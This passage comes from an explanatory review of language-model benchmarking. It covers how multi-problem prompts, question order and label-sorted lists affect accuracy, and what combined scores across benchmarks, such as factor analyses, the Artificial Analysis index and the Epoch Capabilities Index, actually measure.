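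The causes also differ between models that take the same test. Li and colleagues compared which problems lost accuracy in different models, correcting for measurement noise. The average correlation was 0.24 between two models, but 0.81 for one model at different batch sizes, so each model has its own stable set of vulnerable problems. A benchmark that happens to contain many of one model's vulnerable problems will give that model a low multi-problem score, even if another selection of equal difficulty would not.

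A high score under REST can therefore mean that a model reasons briefly, that it reasons long enough on hard problems, that it answers every question, or that it avoids endless repetition. The near-zero correlation between losses on GSM8K and MATH500 is a reason to doubt that these traits go together closely enough for one score to summarise them well. For now, it is safer to treat a multi-problem score as a mixture of several abilities and habits than as a measure of a single ability.

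A tester could measure the parts separately by putting the same target problem first in four kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|
| The target problem alone | |
| The target and irrelevant text | Longer input |
| The target and several trivial questions, with text to match the length | Other questions to answer |
| The target and several real problems of the same total length | Work and possible confusion from the other problems |

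Every prompt would need several runs, since a model sometimes fails a problem on a second attempt even when the prompt is the same. The tester would record the model's accuracy on the target problem, how much reasoning it spent there and whether it answered at all. If accuracy fell mainly between the second and third rows, the mere presence of other questions would be lowering the score, and training the model to keep reasoning for as long as a problem requires might recover the lost points.

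## Findings that changed with the order and difficulty of the problems

The target problem comes first in all four of those prompts because its position might affect accuracy. Wang and colleagues found no clear effect of position, while Pan and colleagues found that accuracy was lower on later questions. Both results held across several models, so at least one of them must depend on a condition that its study did not vary.

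### Early and late questions

For batches of up to 100 texts, Wang and colleagues plotted the cumulative share of errors from the first position to the last. If position had no effect, the first 20 of 100 reviews would account for about 20% of the errors, and most of their curves came close to this. They inferred that models use information about equally well wherever it appears in the prompt, which might explain why batching reduces accuracy so little.

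REST allows a stricter comparison because its rotation puts the same problems in every position. Accuracy was higher on early questions than on later ones, and the gap grew with the number of problems in the prompt.

Pan and colleagues attribute the contrast to the difficulty of the problems. Earlier work had mainly tested simple text classification, whereas contest problems require long reasoning. They suggest that models do worse on later questions because they skip them and because their reasoning on earlier questions adds noise and uses up output tokens. These problems matter little for a list of sentiment labels, since each label takes only a few tokens.

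The explanation is plausible, but the two studies also used different models, prompts and numbers of problems. REST's scores are easier to compare with each other, because the models and the instruction stay nearly the same across its mathematics benchmarks. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 scored 96.20% on single problems and 96.16% with up to 12 problems per prompt. Its accuracy on later questions cannot have fallen much, because the average barely changed and, at 96%, there was little room for gains on early questions to offset a loss. On AIME24, the same model fell from 81.7% on single problems to 52.5% with at most five problems per prompt.

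GSM8K problems also require reasoning, so their difficulty seems to matter more than whether the task is classification or reasoning. But difficulty depends on the model. AReaL-boba-RL-7B lost 14 points on GSM8K, so position might affect its answers even on these problems.

Pan and colleagues also changed the order of the questions within each prompt. For the two AIME benchmarks, they measured a problem's difficulty by how often DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B failed it. Accuracy was consistently higher when the problems went from easy to hard than when the same problems went from hard to easy. According to them, starting with a hard problem leads to long, redundant reasoning, while starting with an easy one encourages the model to be brief.

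Putting the hard problems last worked better than putting them first, so what comes before a question seems to matter more than its place in the list. If late positions were bad in themselves, and hard problems suffered most from them, putting the hard problems first would have worked better. REST's rotation doesn't balance what comes before each question, because it keeps the questions in the benchmark's order. AIME problems generally get harder from the first to the last in the contest. If REST kept the contest order, most of its AIME prompts already went from easier to harder, and a random order might have given lower scores.

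### From random shuffles to sorted labels

Chen and colleagues reached opposite conclusions within a year about the effect of item order in multi-instance processing, where a model returns one combined answer for many items. In their March 2026 study, they took one of their five samples of items for each task and size, shuffled it twice and reran the test. Success rates declined with the number of items in almost the same way in all three orders, so they concluded that order has little effect on overall performance.

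In May, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, grouped the items by their correct label instead. They gave 15 models 2,000 items at a time and asked which of two labels was more common. The five tasks were:

- whether the answers to GSM8K problems are odd or even
- whether short texts name a person or a place
- whether a tweet contains "the" once or more than once
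- whether film reviews are positive or negative
- whether "java" means the island or the programming language

The prompts included only items that two of the models had classified correctly when given one item at a time. In every prompt, 1,100 items had one label and 900 had the other, and the models did not see the labels.

Each set of items appeared in seven orders. One was random. Four placed the majority items first, last, in the middle, or half at each end. The last two were milder and alternated the labels, except for the 200 surplus majority items, which were grouped in the middle or split between the two ends. The correct answer is the same in all seven orders, so any change in accuracy between them is a fault in the model's processing.

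Ordinary mistakes should hardly matter here. Suppose that a model judges each item correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent. It will then assign the majority label to an average of

1,100 × 0.9 + 900 × 0.1 = 1,080 items

with a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 13.4. To get the majority wrong, it would have to end up at 1,000 or below, six standard deviations under the average. Chen and colleagues put the probability at about one in a billion.

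The models did far worse than that. The table shows results for eight of them in percent. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between a model's accuracy on its best and worst arrangements.

| Model | Accuracy on valid answers | Gap on valid answers | Invalid answers | Gap with invalid answers counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7 | 40.0 | 1.1 | 40.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.0 | 43.5 | 21.9 | 33.3 |
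| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.2 | 46.7 | 0.0 | 46.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58.1 | 70.0 | 0.0 | 70.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.0 | 90.0 | 2.2 | 90.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 64.0 | 91.1 | 28.1 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.6 | 50.0 | 88.9 | 20.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 36.1 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 6.7 |

For all 15 models, accuracy on valid answers was at least 40 points higher in the best of the seven arrangements than in the worst. Chance would produce some gap even if order made no difference. Each arrangement except the random one had 30 runs per model. If true accuracy were 75% throughout and the runs were independent, the expected gap would be about 20 points (own calculation), half the smallest gap observed. Accuracy was also generally highest with the majority items first, and more than half of the models did worst with them in the middle. Chance would not produce the same pattern across models.

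The figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.7 deserve little weight because both models usually reached the limit of 20,000 output tokens before answering. Out of 270 answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave about 30 valid ones and MiniMax M2.7 gave 13 (own calculation). Chen and colleagues dropped both models from their later experiments. If invalid answers count as wrong, these two models and gpt-oss-120b fall below the 40-point mark. A model that almost never answers will do badly in every arrangement, so this doesn't make them robust to order. Invalid answers don't explain the gaps in the other models, because no arrangement consistently produced more of them than the rest.

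Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 items and with majorities of up to 90%, using one sample of items each time. The order still mattered with only 100 items. As prompts grew and majorities shrank, accuracy generally fell when the majority items came last or in the middle, but stayed fairly stable when they came first.

### What the reasoning traces show

Full reasoning traces were available for four of the models, and they suggest a simple cause. Chen and colleagues read all 222 traces that ended in a valid but wrong answer. In 72% of them, the model mainly went through items from the beginning and typically stopped within the first 200. Across all valid answers from these four models, right or wrong, 82% of the traces mentioned fewer than 500 of the 2,000 items by number (own calculation).

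In one run, gpt-oss-120b was asked whether a list contained more people or more places. People filled the first 550 positions and the last 550, with 900 places between them. The model listed the first 550 names, identified item 551 as a place, checked a few more items and treated all 1,450 remaining items as places. It never mentioned the last 550 names, and incorrectly answered that places were more common.

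Qwen3.6-35B-A3B made a different mistake with the mathematics problems. It solved the first 40, found that even and odd answers alternated, and then checked every fiftieth problem. Four consecutive checks fell among the surplus even answers in the middle of the list, so all four were even. It rechecked that part, found three consecutive even answers, wrote that "the pattern holds" and declared a tie.

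A model can process an item without mentioning its number in the trace, so Chen and colleagues also estimated how strongly each item influenced the final answer in three models. They used the gradient, which measures how much the output responds to small changes in the input. In all three models, much of the middle had less influence than average. In the two Gemma models, the end had the most influence, and accuracy was higher with the majority last than in the middle. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the beginning had the most influence. On the two tasks in this analysis, that model was always right with the majority first and almost always wrong with it last or in the middle. The gradient results agree with the accuracies but can't prove a cause.

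Telling models to read everything did not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues tried three remedies on three models:

- a hint that a partial scan cannot reliably find the majority
- a suggestion to count in batches and add up the totals
- having the model write its own instructions first

Gaps of 43 to 74 points remained. The hint made little difference, and the batch suggestion helped one model overall but not in every arrangement. Instructions that the models wrote themselves lowered accuracy in all three. All 270 sets that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote limited the response to the final answer, with no intermediate calculations, labels or explanations.

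Raising the output limit for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens cut its invalid answers from 33.7% to 1.1%. But its accuracy on valid answers barely changed, from 75.5% to 74.2%, and the gap only shrank from 62 to 50 points. With the higher limit, 117 of its 270 traces mentioned every item, but 22% of those still ended in a wrong answer, so skipping items is probably not the only cause.

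### Why the random shuffles missed the effect

Both of the team's results can be true, because a random shuffle almost never groups the labels. In a random order of 1,100 majority and 900 minority items, the longest run of one label is typically about a dozen items. The first half of the list contains between 528 and 572 majority items in 95% of shuffles, compared with 1,000 when the majority comes first and 100 when it comes last (own calculations). Even two thousand more shuffles would not have come close to either arrangement.

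A random order can even hide the fact that a model skips most of the list. Take an imaginary model that judges the first 200 items perfectly and ignores the rest (own calculation):

| Arrangement | Majority items among the first 200 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority first | 200 | Right |
| Majority at both ends | 200 | Right |
| Alternating, surplus at both ends | 150 | Right |
| Random | Usually 97 to 123 | Right in about 92% of shuffles |
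| Alternating, surplus in the middle | 100 | Wrong (tie) |
| Majority in the middle | 0 | Wrong |
| Majority last | 0 | Wrong |

In random order, the first 200 items are a fair sample of the whole list. Someone who tested this model only with random orders would see 92% accuracy and might conclude that it reads nearly everything. Over the mix of arrangements in the second study, its accuracy would be about 64%, with a gap of 100 points. Llama 4 Maverick's results are close to this, at 61% and 90 points, but that doesn't prove that it takes the same shortcut.

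The two studies also scored different kinds of answers. In March, the models had to give exact counts or sums, so a single uncancelled error made an answer wrong wherever the item was in the list. A model that skipped 1,800 items would almost certainly give the wrong count in any order. Success rates at 2,000 items were already below 20%, so order could not lower them much. A model can answer a question about the majority correctly despite many errors, as long as they affect both labels about equally. Such a question therefore shows whether a model neglects one part of the list more than another, which exact counting misses.

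Both studies included gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick, so the choice of models can't explain the whole difference. In March, Chen and colleagues left open whether their findings would extend to majority voting. Their statement that order has little effect was correct for random orders and exact answers, but its wording went beyond the evidence.

### More models do not add more layouts

Consistent results support a claim only over the range of conditions that the tester sampled. Suppose that accuracy varies between models with a variance of 100 (in squared percentage points) and between layouts with a variance of 400, and that each combination of model and layout adds another 100. The variance of an average over m models and k layouts is then

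100/m + 400/k + 100/(m × k)

Testing 16 models on one layout gives a standard error of about 20 points. Testing four models on four layouts takes the same number of runs and gives about 11. But a tester who used 16 models and one layout could estimate the error only from the differences among the models. That estimate would be 3.5 points instead of 20, and adding models would make it even smaller (own calculation with invented figures).

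The agreement among Chen and colleagues' 15 models still makes it unlikely that sensitivity to order is peculiar to one developer's model. Similarly, the agreement in Wang and colleagues' results makes it unlikely that the loss on the listing tasks is an accident. But Wang and colleagues also put their texts in random order. All seven of their models could agree on a result that would change if the negative reviews came first, and testing seven more models in the same way would not reveal this.

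### Are sorted lists realistic?

The 90-point gaps shouldn't be read as the error that an ordinary user would face, because they come from lists sorted by label. People who ask a model whether most reviews are positive don't know the labels yet, so they can't sort by them. Chen and colleagues call their test a diagnostic probe, and they did not use lists from real work.

But people often sort by something related to the label. Shops list reviews by star rating, and companies export complaints by date, product or region. Suppose an app gets 900 good reviews, then 1,100 bad ones after a faulty update. In date order, this is the arrangement with the majority last, and the output of a model that gives most weight to the beginning would wrongly indicate that most users are satisfied. Chen and colleagues mention product reviews, social media posts and user records as typical inputs, and these usually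 come with dates. Testing such lists in their original order, and again after shuffling, would show how much the effect matters in practice.

Shuffling the list before sending it takes almost no effort and removes the systematic error, but it does not make the model read more of the list. If the majority were 51% instead of 55%, the hypothetical model that reads only 200 items would be right in just 59% of shuffles (own calculation). It is safer to have the model label the items in small groups and have an ordinary program count the labels, since the program's total does not depend on their order.

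## What a combined score across many benchmarks measures

An ordinary program can average a model's accuracies over many benchmarks without error, but deciding what the average measures is much harder. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a single number seems like a fair summary. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. The correlation was only slightly higher between benchmarks from the same category, such as mathematics (0.79), than between benchmarks from different categories (0.68).

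Psychologists have argued about the same pattern in people for over a century. Krakauer (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on very different ones, and proposed that a single general intelligence explains this. Godfrey Thomson replied that every test draws on many small abilities, and that scores correlate because any two tests share some of them. For language models, another possible explanation is that some models are much bigger than others, a difference with no close counterpart in people.

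### One factor behind three benchmarks

A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among benchmark scores. If the scores on each benchmark are rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the one-factor model is

score of model i on benchmark j = λⱼ × gᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here gᵢ is the model's position on the general factor, λⱼ (the loading) is the correlation between that factor and benchmark j, and eᵢⱼ is the part of the score specific to that benchmark, including random error. If these specific parts are uncorrelated across benchmarks, two benchmarks correlate only through g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings.

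Suppose that a science benchmark has a loading of 0.9, a mathematics benchmark 0.8 and a coding benchmark 0.7. The correlations are then 0.72 for science and mathematics, 0.63 for science and coding, and 0.56 for mathematics and coding. An analyst sees only the correlations and works backwards:

λ² for science = (0.72 × 0.63) / 0.56 = 0.81

which gives back the loading of 0.9. The factor accounts for 81%, 64% and 49% of the variance on the three benchmarks, or 65% on average (own example).

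With three benchmarks, a one-factor model has three loadings to match three correlations, so it nearly always fits, and a good fit is not evidence that one factor is enough. A fourth benchmark makes the model testable. If its loading is 0.6, the model predicts a correlation of 0.48 with the mathematics benchmark. If the fourth benchmark also tests mathematics and the actual correlation is 0.75, one factor is not enough.

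Even a perfect fit does not show what g is. If the logarithm of model size correlated at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 with three otherwise unrelated skills, the skills would correlate with each other just as they would if a general ability had those same correlations with them. To tell the two explanations apart, one would have to check whether the skills still correlate among models of equal size.

Many studies instead use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models. This method does not separate out error. In the example, the first component accounts for 76% of the variance, compared with 65% for the factor (own calculation), so percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable.

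### Three early studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors rather than one. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, which is predicting the next word. The sample was small, more than half of it came from two developers (own count), and the factor model fit the data poorly by the usual standards. Still, a single average can hide their finding that instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language-modelling factor (−0.50).

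Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, studied far more models, because anyone could submit one to Hugging Face's leaderboard. Many submissions were near-copies, so the researchers cut 3,862 models to 591, partly by dropping models with similar names and the same size. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance in scores on 12 tests. The researchers left open whether this factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning skill acquired from training material.

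Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, wanted to predict scores rather than explain them. A scaling law is a formula for how performance improves with the computing used in training. Normally a researcher has to train a series of models to find one. Ruan and colleagues used 77 existing models from 21 families instead, and summarised each model's benchmark results in three principal components. The first took up nearly 80% of the variance and all three about 97%. Within a family, a model's position S on a component followed

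S ≈ θ × log(training compute) + ν

where θ and ν differ between families. Some families therefore get more ability out of the same computing. From these components and results of weaker models, Ruan and colleagues predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent. A combined score can evidently be useful for prediction before anyone knows what it stands for.

### Size and ability in 4,395 open models

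Kearns suspected that the dominant dimension in all three studies was a stand-in for model size. To test this, Kearns used a later version of Hugging Face's leaderboard, taking the results of 4,395 models on 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. The models ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters.

The average rank correlation between two tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicts. Size therefore explains some of the agreement between tasks, but most of the agreement remains among models of similar size.

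In an ordinary factor analysis with five factors, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks share. Model size predicted 47% of the variance in this factor, close to the highest figure for any single task (52%). Kearns concludes that the factor is an illusion produced by size. That seems too strong, since more than half of the factor's variance is unrelated to size, and size predicted almost as much of the variance in the next-largest factor (42%).

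Kearns then proposed a method called the structured capabilities model, which makes two changes. It assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly near the level of guessing, then faster, and slowly again near 100%. It also treats size as a cause of the abilities and not as one of them:

ability = w × log(size) + the part that size does not explain

transformed score = loadings × abilities + error

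The transformation straightens the S-shaped curve. Every model has several abilities, each with its own w, so size can raise one ability more than another. The error term captures effects specific to a single task. Principal component analysis has no such term, so those effects end up in the ability estimates.

Kearns's results make it possible to see what each change did:

| Statistical model | Shares of the largest factors | Misfit (0 is perfect) |
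|---|---|---|
| Straight line, size left out | 72%, 16% | 0.088 |
| S-shaped curve, size left out | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.062 |
| S-shaped curve, size included (structured capabilities) | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.068 |

The dominant factor disappears once the curve replaces the straight line, and adding size afterwards barely changes the factors. So the 72% seems to come largely from fitting a straight line to curved data, and the comparison gives little support to the claim that accounting for size removes the factor. The method separates size from the factors in its equations, but the three large factors in the bottom row still rise with size, which predicts between 38% and 55% of their variance.

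The version without size does slightly better on absolute fit. Kearns prefers the structured version, which includes size, because of the Akaike information criterion, which weighs how probable a version makes the data against the number of quantities it has to estimate. Including size lowers the criterion from 222,038 to 218,743, and lower is better. The improvement is real but unsurprising, since knowing a language model's size should help predict its scores.

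As a harder test, Kearns predicted the scores of the strongest 20% of models on tasks left out one at a time. For each missing task, Kearns estimated the models' abilities from the other 18 and used the weakest 80% of models to learn how those abilities relate to it. The average squared errors, on the transformed scale, were 1.156 for structured capabilities, 1.473 for the principal components of Ruan and colleagues, and 3.561 for model size alone.

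The advantage over principal components is not statistically significant (p = 0.637), nor is it in a paired comparison over the 19 tasks (p ≈ 0.18). About 70% of the advantage comes from one task, working out when someone could have gone somewhere (own calculations). Both methods outperform size alone by a much larger margin, which counts against the idea that the shared dimensions only reflect model size. If they did, results on other tasks would predict no better than a parameter count does.

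The tasks are also all multiple-choice, so skill with that format could inflate every correlation. Kearns named the factors after the analysis found them, rather than testing a theory set out in advance, and warns that the data cannot establish causation. The method needs every model's size, which restricts it to open models because the companies behind the strongest closed models generally keep their sizes secret. Parameter count also leaves out the amount and quality of a model's training text, so a recent small model can beat an older large one.

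### One ability or many that improve together

Hardy and colleagues studied the same leaderboard and reached a different conclusion about the general factor. They used answers to individual questions from all six benchmarks to compare six possible structures. The structure with a separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark fitted worst. They preferred one with a general factor plus a smaller factor for each benchmark, which also predicted held-out answers best. They call the general factor "real and stable", although it rises strongly with model size.

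The two studies disagree more about what to call the pattern in the data than about the data itself. If larger models are better at nearly everything, size is a cause of the general factor, but the factor could still be a real ability. The meaning of a combined score depends on whether size improves one ability that all the tasks need or many separate abilities at once.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds, "deep" and "contingent", that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the deep world, improving one underlying ability makes a model better at everything. In the contingent world, mathematics, coding and vision each require separate work, but scores still rise together because developers work on all the skills customers want.

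The analysis found slight evidence that correlations between benchmark scores depend partly on what developers choose to work on. The first component explained about half the variance in the benchmark data. The second was only borderline significant, but it corresponded to high scores on agent tasks and low scores on vision and some mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

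Mixing old and new models also raises the correlation between benchmarks. Suppose that scores on two benchmarks are unrelated within each generation of models, with a standard deviation of 5 points on each, but that the newer generation averages 30 points more on both. With equal numbers of old and new models, the benchmarks correlate at 0.90 (own calculation with invented figures). Yet someone choosing between two current models could not use their scores on one benchmark to predict which would score higher on the other.

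This affects some of the highest figures in the literature. Krakauer found that one component accounted for 90% of the variance for 19 models on five benchmarks, but that sample runs from Llama 2 to the first reasoning models. Among models released since September 2024, the figure was 64% on four benchmarks. Krakauer links the drop to the arrival of models specialised in reasoning but acknowledges that the sample of four models is too small to confirm this. With so few models, even unrelated scores would give a first component with roughly 60% of the variance (own calculation). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) still found one dominant factor in a larger recent sample, accounting for 75% of the variance for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

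### An index with chosen weights

The data for those 156 models came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models and publishes a combined score. As Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* explains, version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories, each worth 25%:

| Category | Evaluation | What the model has to do | Weight |
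|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Office projects that end in finished files | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows in business software | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source programs | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks at a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific tasks at the command line | 15% |
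| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Problems with numbers, formulas or code as answers | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, with 5 of the 15 points for avoiding false answers | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Hard questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge | 10% |

The weights reflect what the company considers important and don't come from a factor analysis. Strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. A 10-point lead on FrontierCode adds 1.5 points to the index, enough to offset a 30-point deficit on GDP.pdf. That weighting would be a poor fit for a firm that mainly wants answers about long documents.

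A component's influence on the ranking depends on both its published weight and how much models' scores on it vary. Suppose two evaluations each have a weight of 15%, and leading models' scores have a standard deviation of 12 points on the first and 2 points on the second. They then contribute variation of 1.8 and 0.3 index points, so the first has six times as much influence on the order (own calculation with invented figures). Components with the same weight can also differ in precision. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks and HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, but each has a weight of 10%.

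Hardy and colleagues list three assumptions behind adding up scores across benchmarks. Each benchmark must measure roughly one thing, the benchmark totals must be comparable signs of a smaller set of abilities, and answers to different questions must be uncorrelated once those abilities are taken into account. On the leaderboard they studied, the last assumption failed under every structure they tried. Two models can also have identical scores on every benchmark and still differ in their underlying abilities.

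The practical effect was largest at the top of the ranking. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by their estimate of the general factor, accounting for tuning and submitter effects, about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the about 40 models in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

An index doesn't need those assumptions if its users treat it like a decathlon score, a total under agreed rules that need not correspond to any single ability. But Artificial Analysis calls its index a synthesis of "overall language model intelligence" and says it is more useful for comparing models than any other metric. That claim needs evidence about how well the index predicts something outside it. Six of the nine evaluations, with 70% of the weight, let the model use tools (own calculation), so skill with tools could raise most of the index, whatever the subject.

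### An index estimated from the scores

A weighted average works only if every model takes every test. Old models never took the newest benchmarks, and nobody bothers to give new models the easiest ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by estimating how hard each benchmark is. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number of benchmarks at 41. The formula, given in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, comes from educational testing, where pupils often sit different exams:

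expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that determines how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is near D. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The method can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model B scores 73% on the easier one, which puts it 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty, and 27% on the harder one, which puts it 10 points below. The benchmarks are therefore 20 points apart in difficulty. If model A scores 50% on the easier benchmark and model C scores 50% on the harder one, C is 20 points more capable than A.

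This inference depends on B being equally good at both subjects. If B is better at the hard benchmark's subject, that benchmark will look easier than it is, and the method will underestimate C's capability. The method relies heavily on such links. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which describes the method, used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, only about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs (own calculation).

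Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot really capture a model's capabilities. They chose it for simplicity, to see whether the result would be informative. Its prediction errors show its limitations. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some Gemini models showed the reverse. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a highly specialised model may get a low index value despite being very capable in its own field. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics.

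The published 90% intervals express uncertainty about a model's position on the single scale, assuming a single scale is right, so they don't cover this problem. Equal distances on the scale also don't necessarily represent equal gains in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130.

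### What averaging removes and what it keeps

Despite these problems, there is good evidence that a combined score is more useful than a single benchmark. Ho and colleagues used their capability estimates to predict a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. The estimates explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. Capability and time horizons both rise with release date, which inflates the figures for the combined score and the single benchmarks alike, so the comparison is still reasonably fair.

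The statistical reason, which Kearns also gives for using many benchmarks of the same ability, is that errors peculiar to one benchmark tend to cancel. Errors that the benchmarks share do not. Suppose that a model takes ten benchmarks, that each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that all ten are 2 points too high for this model. The developer may have trained it on the answer format that they all use, for instance. The independent part of the average's error is

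3 / √10 ≈ 0.95 points

and the bias is still 2. The typical total error is √(0.95² + 2²), or 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a single benchmark (own calculation). The last column shows how often a 95% interval that allows only for independent errors would contain the true value:

| Benchmarks | Independent error | Shared bias | Typical total error | Interval contains the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
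| 1 | 3.0 | 2 | 3.6 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 2 | 2.2 | 44% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.1 | 1% |

The average gets closer to the true value as benchmarks are added, so the defence of combined scores holds even here. But most of the improvement comes from the first ten benchmarks, and the interval shrinks much faster than the error, so a tester with 40 benchmarks would be very confident of a wrong number.

Such a bias distorts comparisons when it differs between models. Suppose that model A's true average is 80 and model B's is 81, and that only A has the bias. A then scores higher than B 59% of the time on a single benchmark, 77% of the time on the average of ten, and 93% of the time on the average of 40 (own calculation), so adding benchmarks makes the wrong ranking more likely.

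Replacing some of the benchmarks with tests that use a different format or grader can remove an error that would remain after adding ten more benchmarks of the same kind.

The multi-problem prompt format is one such shared influence, since it can affect scores on all five benchmarks in REST's mathematics average. A tester could measure its effect with a structure similar to the one Hardy and colleagues prefer, analysing single-problem and multi-problem scores from the same models together, with one general factor for all the scores and another for the multi-problem scores alone. A small additional factor would mean that the multi-problem average mostly repeats what single-problem benchmarks measure. If the factor were large, the tester could check whether it predicts anything outside the benchmarks.
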